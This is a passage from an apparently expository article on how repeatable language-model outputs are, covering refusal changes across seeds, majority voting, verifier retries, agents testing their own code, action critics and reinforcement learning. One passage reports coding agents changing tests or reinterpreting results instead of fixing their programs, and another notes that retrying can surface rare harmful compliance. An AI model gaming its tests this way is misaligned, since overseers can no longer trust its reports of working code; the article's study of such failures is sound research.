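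### Refusals that change between seeds

Models can switch between refusing and complying within far fewer samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

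Part of that change comes from mixing temperatures. The classification varied across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests at temperature 1 alone, and for 5% to 12% at temperature 0.

The judge caused some of these changes too. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer all five times at temperature 0, but for 9 of them the judge did not give all five copies the same classification. With Llama-3.1-8B, this happened for only 1 of 643 requests. Some changes were only between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, an average of 25% of requests changed classification, but only 11% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

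Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Many of the changes therefore occurred in cases where the right response is unclear. Larsen didn't test larger models, so these rates may not apply to current frontier models.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the majority of three matches the majority of all 20 answers about 95% of the time. Three samples are reasonable for finding a model's usual response, but a majority vote can miss rare compliance. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, at least one answer will comply in 23% of five-sample sets and 64% of 20-sample sets, while the majority will almost always be a refusal. For someone who can retry at will, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so average compliance rates are not a direct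 measure of the risk of deliberate misuse.

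## Experiments on making success more repeatable

A majority vote hides rare failures. This is a drawback in a safety test but an advantage in a product, where the user sees only the winning answer. Developers can also retry until a check passes, let the model test its own work, review each action before it takes effect, or train the model further.

### Majority voting

Majority voting means sampling several answers to one question and returning the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it for step-by-step reasoning in 2022 and called it self-consistency. It raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 17.9 percentage points.

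On a question with only one possible wrong answer, the chance that at least three of five votes are right is

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) + 10p^3(1 − p)^2

Taking a majority vote over five independent outputs raises an 80% success rate to 94% but lowers a 40% rate to 32%. With more votes, the rate approaches 100% if a single output is correct more than half the time, and 0% if it is correct less than half the time. Deterministic decoding has a similar effect.

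Voting can therefore improve repeatability much more than average accuracy. If p is 0.8 on half the inputs and 0.4 on the rest, five votes raise the average success rate only from 60% to 63%, but they raise pass^8 from 8% to 31%.

When there are many possible wrong answers, the right answer only has to be the most common to win a vote. It can still win at p = 0.4 if the model's errors are scattered, but not if the model usually makes the same mistake. Althoubi (2026) found that reasoning made two Qwen3 models more likely to repeat a wrong answer, which suggests that voting corrects a smaller share of a reasoning model's errors. Voting does not correct some errors at all, such as those Kim and colleagues found in their juggler problem.

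Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It doesn't suit actions that have already changed a database. If five copies of the refund agent worked on the live system, the customer might get five refunds before anyone counted the votes. The copies could work on separate databases, but then each would need its own conversation with the customer. Voting on a single proposed action before carrying it out is more practical.

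### Retries with a verifier

If a verifier never makes mistakes and the model gets up to k attempts, the chance of delivering a correct result is pass@k. With p = 0.8, three attempts raise this chance to 99.2%, and the chance of handling the same request correctly eight times in a row rises from 17% to 94%. Retries can't help on an input that always fails, as with system B, and they are safe only if the software can undo a rejected attempt.

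Real verifiers accept some wrong results. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct result and a share f of wrong ones, and the software retries until it accepts something. The delivered result is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This is the chance that an attempt is correct, divided by the chance that the verifier accepts it. It sets a limit that no number of retries can exceed. The table shows the effect when f is 10%:

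| Success probability p | Three attempts, perfect verifier | Three attempts, f = 10% | Unlimited attempts, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 82.6% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 24.7% | 52.6% |

The limit is lowest on hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong. If the model can't do a task at all, retries only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong result. With f = 10%, the verifier accepts a wrong result 10% of the time with one attempt and 65% of the time with ten.

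A superficial check can be much worse than this. Li and colleagues applied weaker checks to the failed Thinkingbox trials they had analysed. One check, which required that the agent end the conversation normally, make at least one change to the database and get no error from its last tool call, would have accepted 67% of the failures. Even if it accepted every correct result, retrying without limit until a result passed would raise a 50% success rate only to 60%.

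### Letting a model test its own work

Many harnesses let a model run its code and revise it before submitting. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured how this affects repeatability in finite element analysis, a method of calculating how structures bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Models wrote Python functions for 17 tasks, with five trials of each. A trial succeeded if the function's results matched those of a reference program on inputs the model hadn't seen.

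Six models worked under three conditions. They either wrote the code in a single response, used a minimal harness called SimpleAgent that let them run Python, or used OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with files, a command line and a web browser. The scores are percentages:

| Model | pass@3, single response | pass@3, SimpleAgent | pass@3, OpenHands | pass^3, single response | pass^3, SimpleAgent | pass^3, OpenHands |
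|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 27.1 |

SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models but pass^3 for only four. With GPT-5.6 Luna, pass@3 rose by 10 points, largely because the model solved two new tasks. It solved each only once in five trials, so they added nothing to pass^3.

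Small differences in the table mean little because, with 17 tasks, one failure on a task that otherwise always succeeds lowers pass^3 by 3.5 points. The best pass^3 is 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.4% with a single response and no harness. Choosing a stronger model therefore improved repeatability as much as using the best of these harnesses.

A harness can also cause failures. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-response trials, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget all five times without submitting anything. Across the six models, 83 of 510 OpenHands trials hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 of 510 for SimpleAgent. The harnesses also differed in other ways. For example, OpenHands had internet access, and some of its runs downloaded files from an earlier version of the benchmark.

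The agents' own tests often missed errors. The six models submitted 926 programs across the two harnesses, and 249 (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues had language models classify what went wrong with the testing, allowing several causes for each program. In 73% of the wrong programs, the tests left out relevant conditions. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes.

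In 28.5% of cases, the program and its tests shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the tests' expected results. Repeating such tests can't reveal the error. In another 12% of cases, the agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result instead of fixing the program.

A model that was good at writing programs wasn't necessarily good at testing them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, in 87% of single-response trials, but only half of its tests both accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. For GPT-6 Astra, 83% of tests did both.

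Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried separating coding from testing. The tester wrote tests from the task description without seeing the coder's source, reused them on later versions, and alone decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable as tester, pass^3 was 88.8%, and with the roles reversed it was 84.7%. The single-response scores were 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

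This is promising, but not yet strong evidence that a separate tester helps. Hamdi and colleagues designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. They also didn't run Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, so some of the gain may come from being able to run code. Both pairings still solved one of the tasks only once in five trials.

### Reviewing an action before it takes effect

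A tester can reject a program before anyone uses it, but a mistaken refund takes effect immediately. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained a critic, a small model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. If the critic objects, it gives a reason and the agent revises the action. The tests covered the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench and two more sets, on telecom and telehealth, from a related benchmark. The table gives averages over the four sets, with Qwen3-32B as the agent:

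| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Trained critic, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

As a critic, GPT-4.1 made the agent less reliable because it flagged about two thirds of the correct actions as wrong, which led to needless revisions. The larger trained critic flagged about 15% of the correct actions. Verifiers can therefore reduce reliability by rejecting correct results as well as by accepting wrong ones.

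The trained critics raised pass^4 without raising the average success rate, so successes became more concentrated on particular tasks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the telecom and telehealth sets have only 18 and 20 tasks but each count as much as the shop set's 115, so one task can move the average pass^4 by more than a point. A critic also has only the information available to the agent at that step, so it can't catch a mistake that becomes apparent only later.

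### Further training

Saeidi and colleagues also trained the agents themselves on successful runs that the critic had reviewed. On the shop tasks, the pass^4 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 5.2% to 14.8% after this training. Training on successful runs without the critic gave 12.2%. The two methods differ by only three tasks, which is weak evidence that the critic's reviews helped.

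The training tasks came from a separate set of 500 shop tasks, so the gain was not due to memorizing the test. But the gain didn't reliably carry over to other businesses. On the airline tasks, training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's pass^4 from 24% to 12%.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way, with the Thinkingbox check as the reward and eight attempts per task. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so they replaced such groups. They also chose 187 training tasks that the untrained model probably solved between 8% and 90% of the time.

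The model's pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8% on the 507 held-out test tasks. In the comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, this model became more dependable on tasks it could already solve, with a higher pass^20 but almost the same pass@20.

The results for individual tasks are more mixed than the averages suggest. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes were statistically significant, and some of those would occur by chance. The trained model solved 19 of the 54 tasks that the untrained model had never solved in 20 trials. Since pass@20 barely changed, the trained model must have failed all 20 trials on about as many tasks that the untrained model had solved. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, because a task with a 5% chance of success per trial has a 36% chance of no successes in 20 trials.

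Li and colleagues don't say which tasks they used to choose the best version of the model during training. If they used the test tasks, 60.8% is somewhat too high. Separate tasks can also share tools and policies, so the gain may be smaller at a company whose tools and policies are new to the model.

Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning also makes new tasks solvable. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that a trained tool-using agent's lead in pass@k over the untrained model grew as k increased. They attribute this to strategies that need several rounds of interaction, which resampling the untrained model doesn't reach. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that training raised the share of mathematical problems solved in all 16 attempts and lowered the share solved in none. On Thinkingbox, the untrained model's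 pass@20 was already 89%, which left little room for a similar increase.

Training could make success more repeatable by teaching an agent to recover from its errors. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after. The trained agent was better at completing a task after a failed command and at rereading its own changes to check them, but error recovery remained its weakest skill. On Thinkingbox, 79% of the untrained Qwen model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which it didn't recover. Reinforcement learning can't correct mistakes that the reward check misses, and it gets almost no signal from tasks the model practically never solves.

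### Costs

Voting with five samples always takes five runs, although they can run at the same time. Retries run one after another but stop at the first accepted result. With p = 0.8, a perfect verifier and a limit of three attempts, retrying takes only 1.24 runs on average and succeeds more often than five votes. However, someone has to build the verifier, and many tasks have no dependable one.

In the finite element study, Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same pass^3 with SimpleAgent and OpenHands, but SimpleAgent cost about 45 cents per trial and OpenHands about 87 cents. Astra with Fable as its tester cost about 77 cents. More checking doesn't always help. Saeidi and colleagues tested limits of two to five rounds of revision after an objection. Token use rose steadily with the limit, but pass^4 was highest at three rounds for one agent and four for another.

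Training takes a lot of computation up front but doesn't require extra runs for each request. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 24 H100 processors. If the version they chose came after 50 training steps, as its label suggests, training involved running at least 7,200 conversations, plus the computation needed to update the model. Adding four extra votes to each of 1,800 requests would also take 7,200 runs.

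Training can also reduce the number of tokens a model writes per request. In *WRIT*, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 artificial customer-service conversations. On τ²-bench, it outperformed GPT-5.1 without reasoning and came much closer to GPT-5.1 with reasoning, while writing far fewer tokens.
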